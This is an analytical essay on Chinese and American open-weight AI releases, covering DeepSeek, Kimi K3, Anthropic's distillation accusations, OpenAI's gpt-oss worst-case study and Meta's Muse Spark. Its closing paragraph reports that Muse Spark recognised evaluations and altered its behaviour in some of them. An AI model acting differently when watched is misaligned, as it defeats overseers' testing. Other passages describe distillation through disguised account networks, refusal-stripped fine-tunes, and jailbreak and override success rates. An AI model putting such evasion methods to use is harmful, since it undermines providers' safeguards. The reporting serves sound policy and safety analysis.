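The Chinese open models that rank above Mistral Large 4 come from companies with different businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud service, and Moonshot is a Beijing start-up that sells access to its Kimi models. All three have published their models, but only DeepSeek's founder has explained why at any length. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, improved their models by secretly training them on answers from its closed model, Claude.

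### DeepSeek's reasons

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money and Nvidia chips from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. In July 2024 a Chinese interviewer asked him how the company could protect its inventions if it gave them away. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that secrecy had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that publishing earned it respect and gave researchers the satisfaction of seeing others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He also wanted Chinese companies to contribute to a technology they had mostly borrowed from the West.

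Ilya Sutskever had also valued openness as a way to recruit people, but he expected OpenAI to abandon it. Liang's interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both moved towards closed models and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang answered. That was easy to promise in 2024, when the hedge fund was funding DeepSeek. He said then that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money, but by 2026 it had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from investors, including Liang himself.

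A transcript of his four-hour meeting with those investors leaked in July 2026. It is useful evidence but not a company statement, and The Low Down, which translated part of it, warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, described the remarks only as "widely attributed" to him and reported that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round days after they spread.

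In the transcript Liang is more tentative than in 2024. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying that DeepSeek's strongest model "may also be open-sourced", because he sees no benefit in closing it. He says the public model is the same one DeepSeek runs for its customers, and that he is happy to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. He expects no loss of revenue, since few others can run the model as cheaply as DeepSeek does. imec's July test, in which DeepSeek's API was cheaper than rented GPUs, gives this some support, though a large hosting company with many customers could lower its costs by keeping its GPUs busier than imec did. Wu objects that nobody can know what a closed DeepSeek would have earned.

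DeepSeek has released its models since R1 under the MIT licence, so ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* infers that the hundreds of millions of dollars a year in business revenue Liang described must come from the API. The Information (2026) put annualised revenue at $400 million or more. This suggests that a company can give its best model away and still sell access to it, at least when its costs are unusually low.

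ChinaTalk also noticed that the dangers of highly capable AI never came up in the four hours. Most founders wouldn't raise them in a pitch to investors, so the omission is weak evidence of Liang's private views. But it does mean his published case for openness never addresses the objection that Sutskever and Demis Hassabis considered most serious.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. It had trained an existing model, V3, on many mathematics and programming problems, rewarding the attempts that a program verified as correct. V3 learned to write longer and more careful solutions.

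DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against 79.2% for o1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it reported 71.5% for R1 and 75.7% for o1. OpenAI had released the full o1 only about six weeks earlier, but had already announced a stronger successor. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens on DeepSeek's API, against $60 for o1, and anyone could download its weights.

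The release made investors worry that developers might need fewer chips than expected, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one day, according to the newsletter writer Linas. Chinese companies and government offices rushed to connect R1 to their internal systems. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* recounts that Baidu, whose chief executive had argued against open source, later began publishing some of its Ernie models. Within days of the release, Altman said that OpenAI needed a different open source strategy.

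R1 also made the prices of closed models harder to justify. DeepSeek claimed that one day's use of R1 would have brought in $562,027 at list prices, 545% more than that day's GPU costs. Its actual revenue was lower because much of that use was free or discounted, but the calculation suggested that its low prices were not simply a subsidy.

### Alibaba turns towards closed models

Alibaba's reasons were more commercial. Ye Jieping, a vice-president of its cloud division, said in 2025 that the company had published Qwen models of every size and type, breaking down barriers between open and closed AI (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI*, 2025). Free models also suited the business, because most of its AI-related cloud revenue came from renting out GPUs.

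The plan's weakness was that a company that downloaded Qwen could rent GPUs from anyone. By early 2026 Alibaba's managers were asking what the free models earned. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a strong supporter of open release, announced his resignation on 4 March, according to a report quoted by Willison. The Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reported that senior managers had been pressing him over the cost of training free models, especially after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models that beat Qwen at coding. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the newspaper that open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business".

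At the start of April, Alibaba released three proprietary models in a week, available only through its own cloud or chatbot, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI giants pivot toward proprietary models to drive revenue, performance* (2026). Zhipu also kept its new GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* said these companies were closing their models because they needed money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government praised open source in its policy documents but did not fund it.

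Alibaba only partly returned to open weights. It published two mid-sized Qwen3.6 models, with 27 and 35 billion weights, but kept the stronger Qwen3.6-Plus closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes how it then kept its next flagship closed too. By August it had released more than 460 open models, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The total shows that Alibaba still cares about developers who want open weights, but most of those models date from before the change. Its policy now looks much like Google's, which releases Gemma's weights but keeps Gemini closed.

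ChinaTalk's forecast of a general move to closed models was less accurate. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 within months, and Moonshot released the largest open model yet in July.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its API on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion weights, against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 1 trillion for Moonshot's earlier K2, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*. It accepts text, images and video. On many benchmarks it finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then among the strongest closed models, and ahead of several other closed models. That put it closer to the best models on sale than R1 had been, since R1 had matched a model that OpenAI was about to replace.

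K3 is much harder to run than the smaller models derived from R1. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which is more than the memory of a server with eight H200 GPUs. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sub-networks, for each token, which saves computation but not memory. Most users will therefore access it through Moonshot or another host.

Moonshot has said less than Liang about its motives. Its launch material describes K3 as "the world's first open 3T-class model" and promotes its coding ability, but doesn't argue that others should publish too. The licence for K2 revealed more about those motives. It required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. This made the free model a useful advertisement for Moonshot, a small company that sells access to the same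 model. K3 has different terms, although *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) still describes them as a modified MIT licence.

The timing also helped Moonshot. Fortune (2026) reported that businesses around the world were questioning what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot could therefore attract them without beating Claude.

### How distillation works

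In its original form, distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher assigns 60% to "doctor" and 30% to "nurse", the student learns to match both numbers. An API customer usually sees only the words the teacher generated, so distillation through an API is cruder. The customer writes a large set of prompts, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes the student to produce the rest.

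The teacher can also write thousands of practice tasks for the student and grade its attempts against a list of criteria. The student's developer can then use the grades as rewards in further training. This grading is valuable for work such as legal analysis, where no program can check the answer and the alternative is to pay experts.

Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make cheaper versions of their own large models. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1, to train six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama, and published them alongside R1. The dispute concerns training on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission, which the main American providers' terms forbid.

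An API provider can see every request but not what the customer does with the answers. A hospital that asks Claude to grade 10,000 patient summaries sends much the same traffic as a laboratory that wants 10,000 grades to train a model. The provider can tell them apart mainly by patterns, such as many accounts sending variations of one prompt at the same times of day, which a careful customer can disguise.

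Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the laboratories got access to Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so they bought access from resellers that controlled large networks of accounts, some of them on other companies' clouds. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Stricter rules would catch more of this but block more legitimate customers. A provider also can't detect a developer training on Claude's answers that other people have posted on the web.

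### The accusations

Days after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek's fullest reply came in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained V3, R1's base model, on web pages, some of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

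On 23 February 2026 Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | reasoning; grades for training; uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions | request data traced to specific researchers |
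| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 21% | agents, coding, use of computers, vision | request data matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | agentic coding and use of software tools | request data, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic attributed the smallest part to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies it accused. The case against MiniMax is the most convincing, because Anthropic caught the company while it was still training a model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The accounts were hard to spot because they averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks.

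Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but the post describes the evidence without including any logs, account records or dates for the campaigns. Publishing them would expose customers' data and teach others how to avoid detection, but without them outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic says that other companies, which it doesn't name, corroborated some of it. TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories had responded by the time it published.

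Fortune (2026) described the alleged conduct as a violation of corporate law. Anthropic's post cites fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, but no statute. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the accusation, because the three companies sell cheaper competitors to Claude. It also used the post to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. However, it estimated that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off Chinese customers.

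### How much distillation could explain

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its figures show that the laboratories made the requests, but Anthropic does not estimate how much the requests improved any model.

The exchanges Anthropic counted were too few to train a strong model from scratch, so the laboratories still had to do the expensive early training themselves. Even at a generous guess of 5,000 tokens per exchange, all three campaigns together would come to about 83 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion, about 180 times as many.

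A few hundred thousand good examples can make a large difference later in training. DeepSeek used 800,000 to train a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which then scored 72.6% on the AIME, not far below R1. In leaked remarks, Liang said that expert-labelled data is a weak point for DeepSeek, that it costs as much in China as in America, and that half of his core researchers are labelling data. This suggests that a stronger model would help most with labelling, and using Claude as a grader would replace some of that work. MiniMax, with 13 million exchanges, could have saved a lot this way. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped with a particular skill, but they are unlikely to explain the general quality of its models.

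Independent researchers have looked most closely at R1. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face told Nature that he couldn't rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples, but that attempts by other labs to reproduce it suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without them. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from customers, so there was less to copy. No comparable test exists for K3, which came out five months after Anthropic's accusation and is strong at coding, one of the skills Moonshot allegedly sought.

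Outsiders can partly check other explanations of Chinese progress. DeepSeek published the design that reduced the memory its models need, and Moonshot released a technical report and some of its training software with K3. Neither company could have learned much about this work from Claude's answers. In the leaked transcript, according to ChinaTalk, Liang also told investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If it did, some of the progress that Anthropic attributes to distillation may have come from hardware that the export controls were supposed to keep out.

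### Two conclusions from the same releases

Anthropic treats the Chinese models as a reason for tighter control. It argues that a laboratory that copies Claude's abilities is unlikely to copy its safeguards, and that open release spreads those abilities beyond any government's control. R1 and K3 also came out so soon after the closed models they rivalled that they left little of the "policymaking runway" on which NTIA's 2024 plan depended.

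This is a stronger argument for restricting access to APIs and chips than for restricting American open weights. The models that Anthropic says the laboratories copied were closed, and an American rule against publishing weights would not bind Moonshot. The safeguards also matter less than Anthropic implies once the weights are public, since users can remove them from any open model, distilled or not. The important factor is the model's capability, which laboratories can also gain without distillation.

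Supporters of open weights draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if the best free models are Chinese, start-ups, universities and governments elsewhere will build on them, and American companies can win those users back only by publishing good models of their own. Anthropic's allegations add another reason. It says DeepSeek used Claude to write answers that avoid politically sensitive subjects, so developers who build on DeepSeek's models may end up with products that avoid those subjects too, without noticing. The argument for American open models has gained support in Washington and among companies such as Nvidia that profit when more people run their own models.

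It leaves open who would pay. Even Alibaba, with its large cloud business, decided it could not afford to give away its best models, and DeepSeek's approach depends on very low costs. An American company that published the weights of its best model would also make distillation easier, because anyone with enough GPUs could query the model without limit and see the full probabilities behind each word, and no provider could close their account.

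## OpenAI's return to open weights with gpt-oss, 2025

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, Sam Altman and five other OpenAI leaders took questions on Reddit. One user asked whether OpenAI would release some model weights and publish some research. Altman replied that the company was discussing the idea and wrote, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He said that OpenAI needed a different open source strategy, but that "not everyone at openai shares this view" and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"* (Sherrer, 2025) quoted the exchange and a reply from Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, who said that OpenAI was considering more open releases but had made no final decision.

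Headlines repeated the phrase without the caveats, which made Altman's personal opinion sound like an admission by OpenAI. Altman also didn't say what OpenAI had got wrong. The user had asked about weights and research, and OpenAI had become secretive about both. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that in the same session he called R1 a very good model and predicted that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

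### Two delays

By the start of April OpenAI had promised an open language model "in the coming months". Willison (2025) quoted Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, saying that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

Altman postponed the release twice. In June he said the reason was "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, a week before the new date, he wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (quoted by Gizmodo (2025)). Aidan Clark, who leads research at OpenAI, made the same point in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025):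 "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI had argued in 2020 that it shouldn't publish GPT-3's weights at all because it couldn't withdraw them, but in 2025 it used the same reason to justify a delay of a few weeks.

### The models and their licence

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a separate usage policy. The larger model has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. OpenAI stored most of the weights at about four bits each, so the model takes up about 65 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

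On a test of graduate-level science questions, the larger model scored 80.1%, against 81.4% for o4-mini, a model OpenAI was then selling, and 83.3% for the stronger o3. It was much worse at recalling facts. Without web access, it answered 17% of the questions on the SimpleQA test correctly and 78% incorrectly, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller model answered 91% incorrectly. OpenAI attributed the errors to the models' small size and noted that a search tool helps.

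Unlike the GPT-4 report, the gpt-oss model card disclosed the models' size and design, and the type of GPU and computing time used to train them. It described the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. That is too little detail to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, although gpt-oss has an open source licence. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the models were hardly "open", because OpenAI was keeping the designs, data and methods behind its most advanced systems to itself.

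Altman described gpt-oss as the result of billions of dollars of research, but the final training run for the larger model took 2.1 million H100 GPU hours, which would cost less than $15 million even at the $6.98 an hour in Patil's cost study. In 2024 OpenAI had told NTIA that only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model should have to test it for catastrophic risk. If only the final run counts toward that threshold, gpt-oss would have been exempt from the tests that OpenAI chose to run on it. This supports Meta's objection that training cost is a poor guide to danger, because a company with expensive models can use what it learned from them to build a cheap one.

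### The reasons of 2020 and the reasons of 2025

OpenAI justified the release partly by what customers wanted. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) named three early partners, AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake, which were trying the models on their own premises or fine-tuning them on specialised data. The company added that open models would help small organisations and poorer countries that couldn't afford proprietary ones.

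OpenAI also made a political case for open weights. Altman, quoted in Fortune, wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) argued that "swing states", countries that had not yet chosen between American and Chinese technology, would have an incentive to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". It also argued that the country with the most widely used models would set standards for the rest.

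The demand was real, since Chinese developers were already meeting it. The political argument is weaker than it sounds, because an autocratic government can download gpt-oss, fine-tune it to repeat official views and use it under the same licence as anyone else. American weights therefore don't commit their users to democratic norms. But an American release can give developers a model whose default answers on politically sensitive subjects don't follow Beijing's line, and it can get them used to American tools. OpenAI compared the benefits to those of Linux, as Zuckerberg had, and its comparison has the same weakness as his. *Open Weights and Open Gates* (OpenAI Global Affairs, 2025) cited a Harvard estimate that open source software is worth nearly $9 trillion to its users, but that figure covers all open source software and can't show what a set of weights is worth.

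In 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for keeping GPT-3 behind an API: revenue, the model's size and control over misuse. By 2025 it had reversed its argument about size, presenting weights that fit on one GPU as a way to reach small companies that couldn't use its paid models.

OpenAI didn't explain why giving a model away no longer threatened its revenue, but the timing suggests it was relying on a much stronger paid model, GPT-5, which it released two days after gpt-oss. It also told developers who needed images or built-in tools that its API remained the best option, and it designed gpt-oss to work with the same software interface as its paid models, so developers who outgrow the free model can switch with little rewriting. By then Chinese companies were giving away comparable models, so OpenAI had less to lose by publishing one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Fortune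 conference that summer that companies in the lead naturally prefer to sell access, while companies behind the frontier publish weights to show how advanced they are and to earn goodwill. Gordon (2025), in *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, concluded that the United States was now the follower in open models. Altman's 2022 proposal to publish a small model before Stability did had a similar competitive aim, but in 2025 OpenAI stated that aim openly and directed it at China.

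OpenAI still accepted that it couldn't withdraw published weights, so before releasing gpt-oss it tried to find out how bad the worst misuse could be. That answers the 2020 objection for gpt-oss, but OpenAI didn't explain why it still hadn't published the weights of older models such as GPT-3, even for researchers who might want to study them. GPT-3 was far weaker than gpt-oss and would almost certainly pass the same test.

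### What the worst-case study measured

Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. The OpenAI team therefore made and tested modified versions of gpt-oss-120b, one that almost never refused and others with extra training in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

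They wanted to know whether any version reached "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than the open models already available. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so o3 served as a reference point. The team's own biology tests gave these results:

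| Test | What it asks | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | above the experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | between the two |
| ProtocolQA | find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert | below the experts |
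| TroubleshootingBench | find the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% for a strong expert | below the experts |

The modified model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and scored lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and on average the model performed about as well as o3. So it knew a great deal but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. This is somewhat reassuring, because practical trouble in the laboratory stops many people who have the right information. But the tests used written questions, and nobody measured whether gpt-oss would help a novice do more in a laboratory.

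Among open models, gpt-oss was usually at or near the top. In SecureBio's tests, the modified version scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's updated R1. Partway through the work, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found that one of these or R1 came close to gpt-oss on most of its own tests. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk. The team had given extra training only to gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated its lead. Findings about marginal risk can also depend heavily on timing, since the same model would have looked like a bigger step a few weeks earlier.

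The cybersecurity results were clearer. The modified model scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and the extra training had no effect larger than the margin of error. Every model scored zero without hints on five simulated networks that required a full attack. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The models managed their time badly, misused their tools or gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone looking for flaws in downloaded code might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

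Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI cut some kinds of biology data roughly in half. Removing dangerous knowledge from the data is attractive because an attacker can't simply restore it. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that cut, so this attempt to build safety into the weights had no visible effect.

The team listed reasons why it might have underestimated the model. It trained the modified versions on little data, used simple tools, and had margins of error several points wide on some results. OpenAI measured what its best methods could get out of gpt-oss in August 2025, but people will be able to apply better methods to the same weights for years.

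### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. The changes included a new laboratory troubleshooting test whose answers weren't online.

METR (2025) says it commented on the method and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report and made it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. METR says its conclusions did not change.

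METR's most serious complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published the scores at which a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share or explain them. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert mark on every one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the finding that a model is below High may depend heavily on how much weight OpenAI gives to one skill. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not that o3 was below the High threshold.

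OpenAI defended the arrangement in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), saying that few organisations outside the big laboratories could repeat such expensive experiments. That is probably true, and SecureBio did test a modified model directly. The weakness was that OpenAI kept the thresholds secret, when it could have disclosed them without anyone repeating the experiments.

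### Why gpt-oss passed and stronger models don't

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must put safeguards on a model that reaches High capability before releasing it. Its filters and account bans work only through an API, so in practice OpenAI can publish a model's weights only if the model would stay below High even after an attacker modified it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that gpt-oss-120b met this condition.

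The same rule keeps OpenAI's strongest models closed. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own, as having High capability in biology. Under its own rules, OpenAI could sell access to that model with monitoring but couldn't publish the weights. The rule is close to what OpenAI proposed to NTIA in 2024 and, like that proposal, suits the company's business. As long as the thresholds stay secret, outsiders can't tell how often safety alone would have kept a model closed.

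gpt-oss also passed on marginal risk, so OpenAI didn't have to choose between the two tests. That choice gets harder as free models improve. Suppose Chinese companies publish models that reach High. A similar model from OpenAI would then add little risk compared with what was already available, but it would still break OpenAI's absolute limit. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could carry open models to dangerous levels without any one release standing out, which is the problem NTIA's definition of marginal risk had left open. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and thought that safe releases would then need new methods, such as weights that resist harmful fine-tuning.

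Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models in July 2026, which has probably made this a practical problem. If OpenAI keeps to the absolute limit, either the best American open models will have to come from another developer, or OpenAI's argument about "swing states" will depend on models much weaker than the Chinese ones.

### How developers received it, and what followed

Developers were mostly pleased on the day of the release. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, found OpenAI's test results surprisingly strong for models of that size. VentureBeat thought the biggest attraction for businesses was the Apache licence, which Chinese developers were also using. Opinion on safety was more divided. OECD's *AI openness* recorded both praise for the transparency and worry that the models would speed up malicious uses.

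In an independent evaluation, *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), the smaller model produced 178 tokens a second, against 128 for the larger one on the same type of GPU. The larger model used 2.6 times as much energy per completed answer. The paper lists eight experts working on each token, while OpenAI lists four, so the paper's figures need some caution.

Developers who host gpt-oss also have to replace protections that OpenAI runs on its own service. The model was about as good as o4-mini at resisting known jailbreaks, but it was worse at obeying the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one such test it followed the operator's instructions 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in the models. It later published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges whether content breaks a given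 policy. OpenAI based it on an internal tool, so other hosts can now run a version of one of the company's own safeguards.

OpenAI has kept its flagship models closed, including GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights while holding the same position it had given the White House in March 2025, when it called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice".

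## Meta's closed Muse Spark and its return to open weights, 2025–2026

On 30 July 2025, six days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Mark Zuckerberg hinted that Meta might open source less. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone an AI assistant far more capable than a person, whereas unnamed rivals, he claimed, wanted to use such AI centrally to automate all valuable work. He wanted Meta to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but he expected new safety concerns and wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. As in 2024, he did not say at what level of capability Meta would stop open sourcing its models.

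Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back open releases. Meta had already told NTIA in 2024 that it judged each release separately and might not always publish, so its position had changed less than the new wording suggested. Its circumstances had changed more. Llama 4 had disappointed in April, and that summer Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the training-data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer in a deal worth a reported $15 billion (Telecomlive, *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*). After spending that much to catch up, Meta had more to lose by giving the resulting models away, whatever it thought about safety.

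### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. People could use it free on Meta's website and in its app, and selected users got a private API preview. Meta claimed in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that nine months of rebuilding its training methods had let it match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. It described the model as competitive at interpreting images and answering health questions, but admitted that it was weaker at coding and long tasks.

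Meta gave no reason in its launch post for keeping Muse Spark's weights private. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and Wang spoke of plans to open-source future versions.

Meta had clear commercial reasons for moving to a closed model. Ars Technica described the reception of the Llama models as middling, both among users and in independent rankings, so Meta was giving up less goodwill than it would have in 2024. The Decoder pointed out that Meta's enormous spending on data centres and specialists eventually had to pay for itself. *Life After Llama* described the API preview as a move to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers, and called the change a significant loss for developers who had built on Llama.

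According to Quartz (2026), the training data for Meta's closed Muse Spark also drew on open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, and Meta said that it used distillation "with strict safeguards in place". Meta was probably within its rights, since permissive licences allow this. But Apache and MIT licences don't oblige a company that learns from an open model to publish what it makes, which is awkward for anyone who expects openness to be reciprocated.

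### Wang's explanation and the safety report

Some weeks after the launch, Wang told Bloomberg why Meta had kept Muse Spark closed, which the launch post had not explained. He said the model had triggered "some high risk areas" during early training, "particularly around bio risk". According to Telecomlive's summary of the interview, Meta had found risks that it couldn't safely contain in an open release, and Wang thought that rival laboratories were meeting the same problem as their models grew.

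Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, supports him on biology. Meta's rules at the time, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. Meta first tested what a model could contribute to a disaster in each area without safeguards. If it rated the risk "high", it could release the model only with measures that brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower".

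Meta rated Muse Spark moderate risk or lower from the start in two areas, including cybersecurity, where it solved 65.4% of the Cybench hacking exercises, against 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta rated the model high risk before safeguards in chemistry and biology because it could not rule out that a public release would materially help someone carry out one of the attacks in its framework.

Meta then trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and began monitoring users' behaviour over longer periods. The deployed system refused 98% of one set of hazardous biology requests, compared with 95.4% for Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Meta concluded that, with these measures in place, it could offer the model in its own assistant, Meta AI.

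None of these safeguards would reliably survive the publication of the weights, so Wang's account follows from rules Meta had put in writing before he gave it. The refusals weren't fully reliable even on Meta's service. Another AI system that pressed the model for forbidden content over several turns, adapting its approach each time, succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, more often than with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

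The same report also contains evidence that complicates Wang's case. Meta ran tests of what it called high-risk bottlenecks, the capabilities that could help someone actually use a chemical or biological weapon, on Muse Spark and on three open models that it did not name. A higher score means a more capable model:

| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
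| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

On these tests, a model that anyone could already download was at least as capable as Muse Spark in biology, the area Wang stressed, though not in chemistry. In 2024 Meta had urged NTIA to judge open weights by their marginal risk. By that standard, the biological argument for keeping Muse Spark closed looks fairly weak, although three tests are a small sample. Under its own framework, Meta instead rated the model by what it could contribute itself, and the existence of open model A did not lower the rating. Both standards are defensible, but Meta had moved from the one that favours publication to the one that favours caution at the same time as it began to compete for paying customers.

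Apollo Research, an outside firm that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. The model frequently reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Meta followed up and found evidence that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch, and concluded that it did not need to delay the release. The finding matters more for open weights than for an API, because once the weights are public a developer has little to rely on except such tests.

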